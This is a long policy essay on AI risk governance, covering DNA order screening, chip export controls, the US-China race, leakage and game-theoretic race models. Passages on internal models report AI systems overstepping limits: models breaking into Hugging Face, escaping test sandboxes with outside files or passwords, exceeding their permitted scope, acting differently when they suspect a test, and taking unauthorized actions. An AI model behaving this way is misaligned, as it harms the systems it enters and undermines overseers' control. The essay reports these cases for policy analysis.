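Drawing this line is easier than classifying questions to a chatbot, because a sequence usually comes with a record of the organism it belongs to. But most known viral sequences are public, and people can train an open-weight model on them after its release. Limits on data therefore work best for sensitive measurements that nobody has published yet, such as how particular changes affect a virus's ability to spread. Vetted researchers could still have access to these measurements.

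### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A design on a computer can't infect anyone until someone makes it. Most laboratories order their DNA from specialist companies, and many of the largest have screened orders voluntarily since 2009 as members of an industry association, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. If the company's software flags an order, an expert reviews it and may ask the customer who they are and what the DNA is for. The company then fills or refuses the order.

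For honest customers, the main burdens of screening are delay and expense. Suppose a company receives 100,000 orders a year, its software flags 2 percent of them, and an expert needs half an hour to review each flagged order. The reviews would take 1,000 hours, a little over half of one person's working year. A large company can easily absorb this cost, but a small one would find it harder. Customers with flagged orders wait longer, and those who study dangerous organisms will have to explain themselves more often than others.

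Screening DNA orders leaves researchers free to use any AI model at full strength. It also works whichever model produced the design, including a foreign or open-weight one, so it does not depend on rival developers holding back. This makes it the most attractive of the methods when competition is the main worry. However, DNA suppliers also compete, and one that skips the checks can be cheaper and faster. Closing the gap left by voluntary screening would require a legal duty on all suppliers and on the makers of benchtop DNA machines. Screening software also needs regular updates, as Microsoft's work on disguised toxins showed.

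Computer security has no equivalent checkpoint. An exploit is already a finished product when it leaves the model, and nobody has to manufacture it.

### How far harmful and useful skills can be separated

How well narrow restrictions work depends on how cleanly a developer can cut out the harmful part. Anthropic's 85 percent reduction in biology applied to elementary biology and medical questions, so it is less encouraging than it looks. The company got better at distinguishing patients from scientists, but it still sends nearly all scientists' research questions to a weaker model because it cannot reliably tell a good purpose from a bad one. To develop a live vaccine, for instance, researchers have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent. Constantin also mentions captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that came from toxins in snake venom.

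The rarity of attackers makes the problem worse. If 100 of every ten million biology questions came from people planning an attack, a classifier that caught 99 percent of those and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest would stop 99 harmful questions and about 100,000 innocent ones. A developer that wants fewer false alarms has to accept more misses or build a much better classifier. Even a better classifier will not help when a vaccine researcher and an attacker would ask the same question in the same words.

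In computer security, Anthropic draws the line between finding a flaw and exploiting it. This makes some sense because a defender can often repair a flaw without a working exploit. But defenders also write exploits to prove that a flaw is real and to decide which of several hundred flaws to repair first, and finding the flaw may be the hardest part for an attacker. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* concedes that making safeguards for security work both strong and precise is a major challenge.

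Dangerous capabilities are easiest to separate from useful ones when the harm depends on specialised knowledge that few honest users need, and hardest when it grows out of a general skill such as programming. Filtering can therefore do more against biological weapons than against hacking. Narrow restrictions can make catastrophic misuse considerably rarer, but they cannot rule it out, because any safeguard may fail and a determined attacker needs only one failure.

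### Who passes the vetting

When a request's wording does not reveal its purpose, an AI company has to consider who sent it. Large organisations can prove they are trustworthy more easily because they have legal departments, a reputation to lose and often an existing contract with the company. OpenAI's criteria include an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider "cybersecurity ecosystem", which also favours a big security firm over a freelance researcher or a small hospital. In April OpenAI had written that it did not think it appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

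Access can also depend on where an organisation is based. At first only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, while Anthropic discussed wider access with the US government. A hospital outside the US might face attackers with good open-weight models before it could get the best tool to stop them. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that some security researchers already complain of this kind of disadvantage under Daybreak Blue. China has also proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting tools for finding flaws.

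Approval is also of little use to an organisation that can't afford to run the model. To help, Anthropic is giving $35 million in credits to groups that secure open-source software, and OpenAI supports a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with limited resources.

Restricting a model to a few users can still protect people who have no access to it. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser, and everyone who installs the repaired version benefits. The case for limiting access to a few capable, vetted defenders is strongest for widely used software like this. It is weaker for software that only one hospital or water company uses, because outsiders are unlikely to look at it. Vetting would be fairer if a public body did it, with published criteria and a right of appeal, but it would probably also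 be slower.

### Models that stay inside the company

Even when the public cannot use a model, its developer's staff usually can, without most of the safeguards. The models that broke into Hugging Face were running with reduced restrictions on hacking because OpenAI wanted to measure their full ability. OpenAI took days to discover the break-in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. Moonshot also had a more dangerous model in-house than the one it released, because it trained an unfiltered version of Kimi K3.1 Pro to measure its filter's effect.

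Later in the summer, OpenAI slowed its work on a new model, Astra, and paused related activities because it could not rule out that the model was able to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets. By November it had built GPT-6 Cyber on Astra and begun offering it to customers, with a risk rating of "Critical", the highest level in its safety framework. Restricting public access therefore did not stop the company from developing the capability further.

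Companies can reduce this risk by training models to stay within their instructions. In test runs without special safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber exceeded its permitted scope 0.07 percent of the time, compared with 5.51 percent for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Anthropic ran similar tests in a deliberately weakened environment, where most tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or passwords from outside the environment in 3.1 percent of these tests, down from 39 percent for Mythos 5. However, Mythos 5.2 identified its situation as a possible test more often than Anthropic's other recent models did, so it may behave differently in real work.

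Narrow restrictions also do little about recursive self-improvement unless developers count AI research as a dangerous capability. Anthropic has started to do so. While training Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it limited their progress in some skills that speed up AI development, such as improving the design of language models, and says related programming abilities did not suffer. Unlike a classifier, such a limit also applies to the company's own engineers, unless they keep a more capable version for themselves.

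## The case for restricting rivals and keeping a lead

Supporters want the United States to limit what China can build before it limits its own companies. They expect this to delay dangerous capabilities in China and widen the American lead, part of which developers could later give up to work on safety. Some supporters care mostly about the lead itself. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on China, praised a new chip rule in November 2026 because it "will help protect America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Dario Amodei wants a lead partly so that American companies can slow down without falling behind.

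### A lead as a reserve of time

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known early version of the argument in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought AI systems could do the work of AI researchers by about 2027 and would then speed up progress so much that a lead of months could decide which country dominated militarily. He argued that the United States could give up some of a one- or two-year lead to do extra alignment work, but would have to rush through this period if it led by only a month or two. Most urgently, he called for better security at American labs, which he thought protected their model weights and research secrets very badly.

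In a February 2025 interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, Amodei said that if the United States were two years ahead of China, it might spend six months making its own systems safe and still be ahead. If the two countries were level, neither could easily stop. A country can widen its lead by going faster or by holding its rival back, but going faster leaves less time for caution. Amodei therefore prefers export controls, although he admitted that the approach "may be futile".

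By January 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei was comparing sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). In his September essay on slowing AI development, he also asked Washington to withhold advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on smuggling and remote access, according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). Such controls would also help Anthropic commercially, since Chinese companies sell cheaper alternatives to its models.

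### How chip export controls work

Chips are easier to restrict than researchers or ideas because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, and those companies depend on American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need an export licence. It also controls exports of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor in an AI chip, and of the equipment for making advanced chips. US rules cover many chips made abroad with American software or machinery, including those from Taiwan.

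The main measure of a chip is its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each operation in bits

The formula includes bit length because chips can do more operations per second on shorter, less precise numbers. Nvidia's H200 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its total processing performance (TPP) is about 15,800, above the basic threshold of 4,800.

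Chip designers adapt to whatever the threshold measures. In October 2022 BIS restricted only chips that were both fast and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its leading chip that exchanged data more slowly. A year later BIS dropped the data-exchange test and added a limit on performance density, which is total processing performance (TPP) divided by the chip's area, to stop buyers from combining many small chips instead. But DeepSeek later trained its V3 model, the basis of DeepSeek-R1, on 2,048 H800s.

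Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the buyer as well as the chip. Before November 2026, exporters needed one to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). They also needed one to supply any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, wherever the company operated. Officials refuse licences for the most powerful chips by default.

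### US policy in December 2026

The controls have changed often since they began:

- October 2022: BIS restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.
- October 2023: BIS revised the performance thresholds in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) and required licences for more countries.
- December 2024: BIS added high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment.
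- January 2025: The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide system with three tiers of countries, as Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) describes. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce it.
- April 2025: The government blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, but relented that summer.
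- January 2026: BIS began to consider sales of the H200 and similar chips to China case by case.
- November 2026: BIS extended the controls to remote access and formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule.

The January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. To sell them to China, an exporter must show that American customers will not have to wait longer for their orders. An independent US laboratory must test the chips, and shipments to China can't exceed half the number sold for use in the United States. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are too powerful to qualify, and the government has never approved their sale to China.

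The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the November rule as a way to stop companies from getting round the controls through data centres in other countries. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre that they know will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance). That is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already provide such access have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because BIS sees a high risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. American companies are exempt from these added requirements.

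The controls are therefore strict on the newest chips and on large-scale renting, but they leave a way to sell older chips that are still very useful for AI.

### Smuggling, renting and copying

Smugglers often buy chips through a company in a third country and send them to China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because successful smuggling leaves few records. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats are seeking records of a chip-diversion investigation in Singapore that involves Nvidia.

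Chinese companies have also used front companies to order chips from foreign factories. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another think tank, reported in 2025 that Taiwan's TSMC had made more than two million processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) for Huawei through such orders. BIS now tells chip factories to presume that an advanced processor is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise or the designer is approved.

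Renting was simpler because it was often legal. A Chinese company could use advanced chips in a Southeast Asian data centre without importing any, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. The November rule blocks much of this renting, though a company can still rent up to the threshold. At 40 percent of their rated 16-bit speed, 750 H100s would do about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in three months, more than half the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1. The rule counts linked data centres together, which makes it harder to spread one large training run across several sites. A company could still serve customers from unconnected sites and keep its own chips for training.

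Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, takes far less compute than developing the same abilities from scratch. In September 2026 the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from models such as Claude and GPT, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and said many AI companies use distillation.

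Anthropic had earlier reported more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it attributed to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so many could have looked like ordinary customers' accounts. A company can block suspicious accounts and hide some of a model's reasoning, but any answer that helps a paying customer may also help train a rival's model.

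Chinese developers also learn from published research and from methods that American companies have already shown to work, and chip controls alone can't prevent this. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without this learning. On this estimate, American companies lose about half of their potential lead this way.

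### Whether the controls have worked

The best evidence for the controls is the difference in compute. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in its dataset of AI supercomputers, and China about 15 percent. The dataset covered only a fraction of the world's total, and Chinese companies may have hidden some of their supercomputers. American companies also have more money to spend on chips, so the controls do not explain the whole difference.

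Some Chinese developers do blame the controls. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research on its next models.

Chinese factories have not filled the gap left by US export controls. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of the controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Later press reports said Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main AI chip in 2026. If both figures are right, output would triple within a year, so the controls may protect the American advantage for only a limited time.

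Chinese companies have nevertheless built very good models. DeepSeek-R1 came out only a few months after the first American reasoning models, and Kimi K3.1 Pro nearly matched Claude Opus 5.5 on one programming test. Amodei argued in the ChinaTalk interview that DeepSeek's low costs mostly followed an existing trend, in which the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $6 million in two years. Chip controls therefore can't stop a rival from gaining an ability for long once American companies have developed it. They are more useful at the frontier, where companies keep spending more to build the next model.

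Beijing's policy makes the effect of the controls harder to measure. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that around 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 for permission to enter mainland China. The United States had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing restricted imports because it wanted companies to use Chinese processors. That month Nvidia announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping its licensed chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth of them there in the previous quarter, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

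Jensen Huang argued that keeping American chips out of China would help Nvidia's Chinese competitors. That may be true, but Beijing seems willing to protect those competitors even when American chips are available. China's chip shortage is now partly due to Beijing's refusal to accept those chips. The export controls have probably slowed Chinese developers, but nobody can say by how much.

Chips may matter more in the future if AI systems take over much of AI research, because a country with five times as many chips could run about five times as many automated researchers. In that case, chip controls that failed to stop China from matching last year's models could still help the United States stay ahead.

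### Whether anyone would spend the lead

A lead makes AI safer only if whoever holds it uses some of it to slow down. Amodei gave the example of a six-month delay, assuming a two-year lead. If the lead is six or seven months, the same delay uses up nearly all of it unless China slows down too.

The companies that would have to slow down also compete with one another. Suppose three American companies are one month apart and the best Chinese company is seven months behind the leader. If the leader stops for three months, the United States stays ahead, but that company falls to third place at home. Export controls don't change this, so they would need to come with a domestic rule that makes the other two wait too. Amodei's wider plan includes such a rule.

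The US government has adopted only half of this strategy. It restricts chips, but Trump has called efforts to slow American AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, KPBS reports. Trump treats staying ahead as the goal, and there is little sign that a bigger lead would make him more willing to slow down. Delaying China longer might even weaken the pressure for safety rules if Americans concluded they could win easily.

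OpenAI slowed its work on Astra during the summer, and Anthropic now waits 14 days, about 7 percent of a 200-day lead, before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also says Anthropic has sacrificed parts of its commercial lead for its mission. These sacrifices are small compared with the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain.

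Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the United States would not have enough time even if it used its whole lead for safety work, because he expects that reducing the risk to a very low level will take many years longer than the lead will last. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume development only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing, while trying to slow China down. Nobody knows how long the safety work will take, but the longer it takes, the less a national lead can substitute for an international agreement.

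### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, doubt that a country could peacefully race to an overwhelming lead. Their paper *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that rivals would disable that country's project first. The paper calls this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

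A government that sees a rival approaching superintelligence has reason to fear that the rival will dominate everyone else or lose control of the system. The government could start with espionage and covert interference with training runs, then move on to cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling, and finally bomb it. Large data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage. If every government knows this, none has much reason to rush to build superintelligence.

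The danger of war grows as one country gets closer to winning, because its rivals have more reason to attack its project. Suppose a government expects a loss of 100 units if its rival's project succeeds, and puts the chance of success at 30 percent. Its expected loss is 30. Covert sabotage that reliably stops the project at a loss of 10 would be worthwhile, but an air strike with an expected loss of 60, because it risks a war, would not. If the chance of success rises to 70 percent, even the air strike looks worthwhile.

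A large lead may not give its holder time to be careful, because it may persuade the country behind that it has to act soon. Hendrycks and his co-authors want to keep advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists, and they want the United States to compete economically, but they oppose a secret national programme to reach superintelligence first. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, expected the US government to launch such a programme and thought it should.

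The comparison with nuclear weapons has limits. A country can usually tell whether someone has launched a missile, but it may not know how close a rival's training run is to superintelligence, because progress can come from a better algorithm in an ordinary-looking data centre. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe, so a mistaken fear could start a conflict. Covert sabotage is also hard to trace, which makes retaliation less likely and sabotage more tempting, perhaps even against a project that poses no threat.

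James Fearon argues in the same collection that advanced AI would not let a country safely disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. If leaders believed this, the country that was behind would have less to fear from losing the race and less reason to attack, so the threat of sabotage would be a weaker deterrent. Superpowers might still hold back for fear of escalation, but that is a fragile basis for safety because a successful act of sabotage only delays the other side until it repairs or hides its facilities.

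### Whether restrictions feed the race

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that US controls have helped create the race they are supposed to help the US win. Officials in the US and China now see AI as a contest in which one side's success threatens the other, so neither side wants to share information about safety. The article cites Amodei's own 2017 warning that a race between the two countries could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". It also warns of a danger to Taiwan, which makes the most advanced AI chips. If Beijing believed that American companies were close to a decisive breakthrough with those chips, it might act against the island in ways it would not otherwise have considered.

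The controls are also expensive. The Cairo Review puts the cost of disruption to the chip industry at hundreds of billions of dollars and notes that China retaliated by banning exports of critical minerals. The investment bank Jefferies expects the November rule to reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), but Nvidia expects no effect on its total revenue because other customers are waiting for its newest chips.

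Supporters reply that China would want to lead in AI with or without the controls. It has strong economic and military reasons to do so, and it has long tried to reduce its dependence on foreign chips. The Cairo Review objects that China's leading AI companies are civilian and have few links to its military. That offers little reassurance about a dual-use technology, because a government can use a civilian company's model to find flaws in an enemy's software. Even with the controls in force, the two governments planned talks on frontier AI safety for September 2026, according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*.

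The more ambitious reply is that controls give China a reason to bargain. Aschenbrenner thought China would accept a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. Amodei similarly hoped in 2024 that isolated adversaries would eventually prefer the terms offered to everyone else. The United States could offer chips in exchange for restraint. But a country that expects to lose permanently may race harder or sabotage its opponent, and a winner may no longer see a reason to offer generous terms.

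China's reaction so far gives this reply little support. Its Foreign Ministry dismissed Amodei's warnings about China as fearmongering, and its Commerce Ministry promised countermeasures after the November rule. Beijing also turned away most of the H200s on offer, so older chips seem to give the United States little bargaining power, though newer ones might give it more. But the United States has not asked for restraint in return for chips. Its conditions for selling H200s cover American supply, testing and who may use the chips, and a Chinese company can't improve its chances of buying them by accepting limits on what it builds.

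## Whether one side's restraint works when rivals continue

The United States restricts what Chinese companies can buy but does not slow its own companies, because it expects China to carry on regardless. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. AI company employees who signed the July statement on pacing acknowledged a similar problem between companies, saying that none could slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure", Axios reported at the time.

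People who say "if we stop, they will build it anyway" can mean different things. Some mean that restraint changes nothing, because rivals will do everything the restrained company gave up. Others mean only that it helps less than its supporters hope. The most serious claim is that restraint makes things worse, because a less careful developer takes the lead. Bessent seems to have had this in mind when he added that if China pulled ahead, "then nothing else matters". A company may still choose restraint that it expects to help only a little if the sacrifice is modest, but it should not choose restraint that it expects to make the world more dangerous.

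### Leakage

Climate economists use the word leakage for what happens when a carbon tax drives factories abroad and part of the pollution goes with them. In AI, leakage is the share of restrained activity that rivals take over. If a company gives up an amount of activity *R* and leakage is *L*, the real reduction is:

*R* × (1 − *L*)

Suppose a company cancels 100 risky training runs and its rivals respond by adding 60. Leakage, the share of the reduction that rivals offset, is 60 percent, and the world has 40 fewer risky runs. At 100 percent leakage the total doesn't change, and at 120 percent the restraint backfires, leaving 20 more risky runs than before.

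Leakage includes only the training runs that rivals add in response to a pause. Chinese companies would be training models whether or not American ones paused, so their continuing does not show that a pause would achieve nothing. People who argue that "they will build it anyway" often confuse the runs rivals would have done regardless with the runs they add in response.

Comparing the number of runs one side cancels with the number its rivals add treats every run as equally dangerous. If one side cancels 100 runs and its rivals add 60, leakage is 60 percent. But if the rivals' runs are twice as likely to cause a serious accident, those 60 add as much risk as 120 of the cancelled runs, and restraint increases the total risk. Restraint breaks even when leakage multiplied by the rivals' relative danger equals one. Someone who argues that restraint makes things worse therefore needs to know more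 than that rivals exist, including how many runs they would add and how much less careful they are.

OpenAI has published a rare measurement of how activity shifts when part of it is restricted, though only within one company. In August 2026 it restricted work on its Astra model to more secure computing environments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, while the amount used for other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class work had used about a quarter of the total and that the total fell by only about 2 percent. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* concludes that the compute "moved rather than stopped".

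That is a fair description of the chips but not of the risk, because the other models had not given OpenAI the same reason for concern. Probably much less than 85 percent of the danger moved with the compute. The week before was also unusual, because most of the Astra work in late July and early August was meant to test new security measures. Finally, a company can reassign its own idle chips overnight, whereas a rival that wants to take over a competitor's abandoned work may have to buy chips and hire people first.

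### Two games with different answers

Leakage describes what rivals do, but not why they do it. For that, consider two companies that must each decide whether to hold back or continue. If they make the same choice, each earns a profit of 5. If only one continues, it earns 9 and the other earns 1. Continuing also creates a risk of disaster, which costs each company an expected 3 whether one or both of them continue. In this table, A's result comes first in each pair:

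| | B holds back | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 5, 5 | −2, 6 |
| **A continues** | 6, −2 | 2, 2 |

If company B holds back, company A gets 6 by continuing and 5 by holding back. If B continues, A gets 2 by continuing and −2 by holding back. The same is true for B, so each company does better by continuing, whatever the other does. Both therefore continue and get 2, when they would each have got 5 if both had held back. Promising to hold back does not solve this prisoner's dilemma, because each company gains by breaking its promise.

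The result depends on the disaster being fairly cheap for the company that causes it. Now assume that a reckless winner also loses, because a system that it cannot control would ruin it along with everyone else. The expected cost of a disaster rises from 3 to 6, and nothing else changes:

| | B holds back | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 5, 5 | −5, 3 |
| **A continues** | 3, −5 | −1, −1 |

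A still does better by continuing if B continues. But if B holds back, A now does better by holding back too, because it gets 5 instead of 3. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while each is tempted to run after a hare. The companies can cooperate without being forced to if each is confident enough that the other will hold back. With these numbers, A should hold back if it thinks there is more than a two in three chance that B will. If the expected loss from a disaster rises to 8, a one in two chance is enough.

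Some company leaders talk as if they were in a stag hunt. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff in September he might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival companies. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Such statements are weak evidence of a stag hunt, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also like its rivals to stop and has nothing to lose by saying so. A company would reveal more about its motives by stopping first, or by accepting a check that would catch it cheating.

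Bessent's remark describes a prisoner's dilemma, because if falling behind is the worst possible outcome, continuing is always right. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) disagree with him in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They argue that a race could end with people losing control of AI altogether, so that the country in front loses too. They also think that China does not yet appear bent on reaching superintelligence first, and that American haste could provoke the race it is meant to win. They want the United States to make AI safer both on its own and through cooperation.

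Both tables also assume that a second reckless company adds no danger to the first, which is how they represent the argument that "they will build it anyway." Suppose instead that the expected harm is 6 if one company races and 11 if both do. If B continues, A now gets −6 by continuing and −5 by holding back, so it should hold back whatever B does. Two companies could well be more dangerous than one, since they have twice as many test environments for a model to escape from and twice as many sets of weights to steal.

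### A race with one winner

In the tables, each company either races or holds back, but in practice most keep developing AI and choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice for teams competing to build the first very powerful AI.

Each of *n* teams has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. For example, a team with capability 1.4 and safety 0.9 scores 0.5 and loses to a team with capability 1.1 and safety 0.4, which scores 0.7. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, so the chance of disaster here is 60 percent.

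Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team with an *e* of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, while a team with an *e* of 0 doesn't care who wins.

The calculation is simplest if nobody knows how capable anyone is, including themselves. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by about *ε*/*µ*. Winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team also becomes *ε* more likely to cause a disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when:

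*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*)

If the formula gives more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. As the number of teams grows, each is less likely to win, so it less often suffers from its own carelessness. That is why safety falls. Here are the chances of disaster from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas when *µ* is 2 and enmity is at its maximum of 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
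|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk, and if all the teams are weak, one that does so wins. When every team's capability is public, the leader sets its safety level according to its lead over the second team. The level equals that lead divided by the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. With full enmity, a lead of 0.3 therefore means a safety level of 0.3 and a 70 percent chance of disaster. If enmity were half as strong, the same lead would allow a safety level of 0.6.

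There are exceptions. When enmity between teams is low and risk-taking matters more than skill, making every team's capability public can be safer than having each team know only its own. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams can reduce the danger, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took big risks.

In the model, the effect of a company's restraint depends on whether it leaves the race or only slows down. A team that leaves altogether usually makes the race safer, even though the others carry on. When no team knows its own or its rivals' capability, going from five teams to four in the example lowers the chance of disaster from 60 to 50 percent. But a leader that slows down temporarily and then resumes may have a smaller lead, and so less room for precautions when they matter most. A government has to consider the same risk,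 since an early American pause that makes little difference to safety could use up time the country would need later.

The teams in the model all have the same values and differ only in capability, so none is careful or reckless by temperament. This leaves out the reckless rival that critics of restraint fear most. The model also covers only one race, with no smaller accidents along the way to frighten the teams. It is more useful for showing how competition erodes precautions than for predicting what happens when a particular company stops.

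In Armstrong and colleagues' model, openness about capability makes the front-runners more nervous. This complicates pacing, because companies can't agree to slow down together if they don't know how far along the others are. Armstrong and colleagues accept that secrecy interferes with trust. In November 2026 OpenAI published its models' progress on perplexity to help establish a shared measure, even though the figures were competitively sensitive. This kind of openness is most useful when an agreement follows, and riskier while everyone is still racing.

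### Learning, signals and norms

A follower can learn from a leader's papers and products, and from staff who change jobs, so it has less to learn when the leader slows down. Suppose a follower makes ten units of progress a month, four of them by copying. If the leader stops, the follower first uses up whatever it has not yet copied and then slows to six units a month. The gap still closes, but more slowly than the leader may fear. Leakage can even be negative in this case, since restraint by one company slows another. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimates that learning from American companies roughly halves China's lag, which suggests that this slowdown could be large.

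Rivals might also conclude from a pause that the danger is real, or that they have a chance to overtake. A company that says it paused because its new model may be extremely good at hacking also tells everyone else that such a model is possible.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the break-in at Hugging Face and the risks of Astra as reasons to strengthen the company's safeguards. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Meanwhile, Meta was speeding up, according to the same headline. A few days earlier, Anthropic had said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios'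 *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

Two weeks later Anthropic disclosed a pause of its own. It had stopped its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks, and some of that work had still not resumed, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). OpenAI's example probably didn't cause Anthropic's pause, though it may have encouraged Anthropic to talk about it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, traces the pause to incidents that Anthropic had reported in late July, before OpenAI's announcement.

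There is better evidence that companies copy each other's procedures. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted policies similar to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out what safeguards a model needs at each level of capability. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that OpenAI also quickly matched Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators in September.

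Dario Amodei thinks recruitment helps such practices spread. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then tend to become much more interested in it. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may exaggerate to please their new employer. His more serious objection is that Anthropic, which stays near the front of the race partly to influence the other companies, makes them race harder by being there. If the practices it spreads are too weak for what is coming, the harm from the extra speed may outweigh the benefit of its example.

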